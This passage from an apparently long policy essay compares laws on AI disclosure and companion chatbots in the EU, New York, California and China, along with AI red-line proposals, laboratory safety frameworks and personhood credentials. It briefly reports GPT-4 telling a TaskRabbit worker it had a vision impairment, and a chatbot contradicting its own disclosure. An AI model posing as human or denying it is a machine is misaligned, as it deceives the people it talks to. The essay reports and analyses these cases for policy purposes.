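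Article 50 also requires companies whose systems generate text, sound or pictures to add marks that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, as must anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest. The disclosure rule for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

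The Act's preamble justifies these duties by the risk of impersonation and deception, which it says exists even in systems the Act doesn't otherwise class as high-risk. It also asks providers to consider people vulnerable because of age or disability. That matters for people like Thongbue Wongbandue, who was not the circumspect person that the "obvious" test assumes. Article 50 requires the disclosure to be clear but doesn't expressly forbid a machine to contradict it later, as his chatbot did. AB 410 would have forbidden such contradictions.

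The Commission's guidelines address a machine that poses as human on its own initiative, as GPT-4 did when it told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* reports that the draft covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent should disclose that it is an AI whenever its provider can't predict whether it will meet a human. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding, so courts will have to decide what counts as obvious and how clear a notice must be.

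These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act, changed little in Article 50, where the Commission's page marks only one amended paragraph, about codes of practice. SAIG, a compliance guide, reports a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August. In the Commission's original proposal, the grace period covered only adding the machine-readable marks, not telling people that they were talking to AI. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

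### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship, for example by remembering personal details and asking about the user's feelings without being prompted. Companies that run them must tell users at the start of every interaction, and at least every three hours afterward, that they are not talking to a human. They must also look for signs that a user is suicidal and refer that user to a crisis service. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect* gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day.

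Governor Kathy Hochul explained the law to AI companies in an open letter quoted in WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). She wrote about "a time of unprecedented loneliness" and young people who turned to AI for friendship, and did not mention fraud.

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. If users might take a companion chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that it is a chatbot. According to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*, the company must also remind users under 18 every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law does not cover customer service bots or ordinary voice assistants.

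A reminder that a chatbot is artificial is an odd way to help with loneliness, because someone three hours into a conversation with an artificial girlfriend probably remembers that she is artificial. The duty to respond to suicidal messages addresses Hochul's worry much more directly.

New York's legislators went further in a law that Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans certain "unsafe" features when a chatbot talks to someone under 18. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) reports that the chatbot may not present itself as human, alive or capable of human emotions, claim a personal relationship with the child, offer opinions as its own, flatter the child, or encourage secrecy. It also may not use what the child said about health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier. Most of these features, if they are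 dangerous, are dangerous even to a child who knows that the chatbot is a program. The ban on claiming emotions resembles Suleyman's proposal that AI should not seem conscious, though he wanted it for users of all ages.

The law covers most chatbots that hold adaptive conversations, whether or not companies sell them as companions. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are so broad that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends" and prohibited behaviour begins (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, the law doesn't define flattery (The Indian Express, *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*),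 so a chatbot tutor that tells a child "good question" might count as flattering the child.

California also passed a law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

The most prominent enforcement so far has relied on older laws. In October 2026 at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, coaches people to kill themselves, and pretends to be compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product. The alleged deception concerns ChatGPT's safety and compassion, not whether it is a machine.

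### China's rules on humanlike interaction

Five Chinese government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, published rules in April 2026 for what they call anthropomorphic interaction services. The rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to emotional interaction with AI that imitates human personality and ways of communicating, so they are closer to the American companion laws than to Article 50.

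China's rules on humanized AI services require providers to promptly identify and respond to risks to users and to give users an easy way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. The rules also prohibit some services. Providers are liable if they don't comply, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Under the draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025, providers were to make clear to users that they were talking to AI and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

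The requirement for an easy exit seems aimed at people who can't stop talking to the machine, rather than people who don't know it is one. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the concerns behind the rules, along with cybersecurity and information security. The aims listed in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) include protecting national security as well as individuals' rights, so the government is not concerned only with lonely users.

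### The call for red lines

In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Bengio, Harari and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The campaign lists human impersonation as a possible red line, along with nuclear command and lethal autonomous weapons. The proposed ban covers systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" without disclosing that they are AI. The campaign does not endorse any particular line, and the signatories may not all agree with every example. When its organisers held workshops in five countries, impersonation was not among the six dangers that came up each time, which were weapons of mass destruction,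 loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and harm to children.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes a stricter version. It would forbid people to direct an AI to impersonate someone and require developers to build systems that never claim to be human, even when instructed to. GPT-4.5 would have failed this requirement when Jones and Bergen gave it a persona. The post acknowledges that developers probably can't prove that their language models will stay within such limits, because the models learn by imitating people and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. It argues that developers should then build something else. If governments applied this literally, they would have to keep nearly every current chatbot off the market.

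### What the laboratories count as dangerous

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would require them to add safeguards or stop work on a model. None of the three best-known frameworks has included passing as human among these abilities.

The first version of OpenAI's safety policy, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would address persuasion by other means, such as restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. Anthropic's policy has concentrated on chemical and biological weapons and on AI that can do AI research. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that very persuasive models might be dangerous but thought the ability too poorly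 understood for a firm commitment. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind also has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.

It makes sense to leave out passing as human, since many harmless models can now pass with the right prompt. A model could also reach DeepMind's manipulation threshold without passing, because machines can persuade people without seeming human.

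The companies have rules about posing as human, but they put them elsewhere. Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses to disclose that their customer-facing chatbots are AI, and the company trains Claude not to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The companies forbid concealment as misuse, much as they forbid spam, but don't treat it as a reason to halt development.

### Ability, concealment or effect

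As the table shows, these rules target ability, concealment or effects. A rule about ability applies to what a machine could do, even if nobody has used it that way. A rule about concealment applies when people don't know what they are dealing with, and a rule about effects applies whether or not they know.

| Rule | In force | What it requires | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | July 2019 | No hidden bots that deceive people to make sales or win votes | Concealment |
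| New York companion law | November 2025 | Regular notices; help for suicidal users | Concealment and effect |
| California companion law | January 2026 | Notice where users might be misled; reminders for minors | Mostly concealment |
| Chinese rules | July 2026 | Response to risks; easy exit | Mostly effect |
| EU Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Notice by the first interaction, unless obvious | Concealment |
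| New York law on minors | January 2027 | No posing as human, flattery or claimed emotions | Concealment and effect |
| Laboratory frameworks | Voluntary | Safeguards above certain thresholds | Ability |

Walsh's proposal was stricter than any of the laws in one respect, because he wanted designers to avoid making machines humanlike as well as disclose that they are machines. A chatbot that identifies itself as a machine and then talks exactly like a person satisfies Article 50, but not Walsh's design requirement.

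Governments have mostly treated passing as human as harmful in particular circumstances. No law in the table restricts a machine simply because it could pass. The laboratories do restrict machines for their abilities, but they test for those abilities directly.

### Fraudsters won't disclose

The obvious objection to a disclosure rule is that criminals will ignore it. If the fraudsters who imitated Arup's finance chief had worked in the EU, Article 50 would presumably have required them to label their imitation as a deepfake, but a fine for not doing so is unlikely to deter people who are prepared to steal millions.

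The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose their bots. It argued that honest companies would, and that people who often saw such notices would learn how common bots are and become more careful. That might happen, but the notices could also make people less careful. Suppose that 1,000 unlabelled accounts include 800 that belong to people, 150 that belong to honest bots and 50 that belong to fraudulent ones. An account then has a 20% chance of being a bot. Once the honest bots carry labels, an unlabelled account has only a 5.9% chance of being one (50 out of 850). People may reasonably conclude that unlabelled accounts are mostly human and relax, even though the chance that an unlabelled account is fraudulent has risen slightly, from 5% to 5.9%.

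A better reply is that much of the trouble doesn't come from criminals. Meta, Character.AI and the University of Zurich are established organizations that can be identified and held to account. A company with billions in turnover has good reason to obey a rule if breaking it could cost 3% of that turnover. Disclosure rules can therefore work against businesses that would profit from passing their machines off as human, while police have to pursue fraudsters under fraud laws. The rules are likely to help most where people care whether a human or a machine is speaking.

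### Detection is weak

A rule is also hard to enforce if nobody can tell who is breaking it. Even the AI-text detector GPTZero makes far too many mistakes to justify banning someone's account. The California committee cites researchers who used models like ChatGPT to create social media accounts that platforms neither detected nor removed. It also quotes an estimate that bots made up between 25% and 68% of Twitter's accounts in 2022, a range so wide that it suggests nobody knew the true share.

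But regulators can enforce disclosure rules without recognising machine-written text. They can demand a company's records, question its staff, or open an account and see whether a notice appears. These methods work much better against a company with an office than against an anonymous network of fake accounts in another country.

The marks that the EU requires in generated content may help with pictures and sound, but they are less reliable in text, where rewording can often remove them. A criminal can also use a model that adds no marks. Article 50 requires the marks to be only as robust as is "technically feasible".

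### Proving that you are human

If nobody can reliably identify machines, websites could ask people to prove that they are human. Short puzzles no longer distinguish people from machines well, so newer schemes check a person once and issue a digital credential.

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues describe how such a scheme could preserve privacy. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that you are a real person and have not already received a credential. Your phone then stores a secret number, $k$. When you join a website called $s$, the phone can calculate

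$$n_s = H(k, s),$$

where $H$ is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends $n_s$ with a mathematical proof that it came from a valid credential, without revealing $k$ or your name. If you try to open a second account on the same site, the number will be the same and the site can refuse. Another site gets a different number, so the two can't compare records to find out that you use both.

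This answers part of Schliesser's worry about compulsory identification. A dissident could write under a false name and still prove she was a person. But the issuer would know who had applied, and a hostile government could refuse to give her a credential. People without documents might not get one either. The scheme would also be voluntary only in name if every large website required a credential.

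The best-known working scheme for proving that a user is human raises serious privacy concerns. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to make sure that nobody registers twice. It says its design keeps the scans private, but people can't replace their irises as they would a stolen password. Kenya suspended the project in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024.

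Even a perfect credential would prove only that a person had opened the account. That person could let a language model write every message, or sell the credential. If credentials sold for $50 each on the black market, the $50,000 cost of a thousand fake accounts might deter a spammer, but a romance fraudster needs only one account and could earn the $50 back from a single victim.

Some of these checks are being introduced anyway, to protect minors. New York's law on minors requires a company to verify that a user is an adult before offering any of the banned features, and the company can't just take the user's word for it. Adults who want a chatbot that talks like a friend will therefore have to prove that they are adults.
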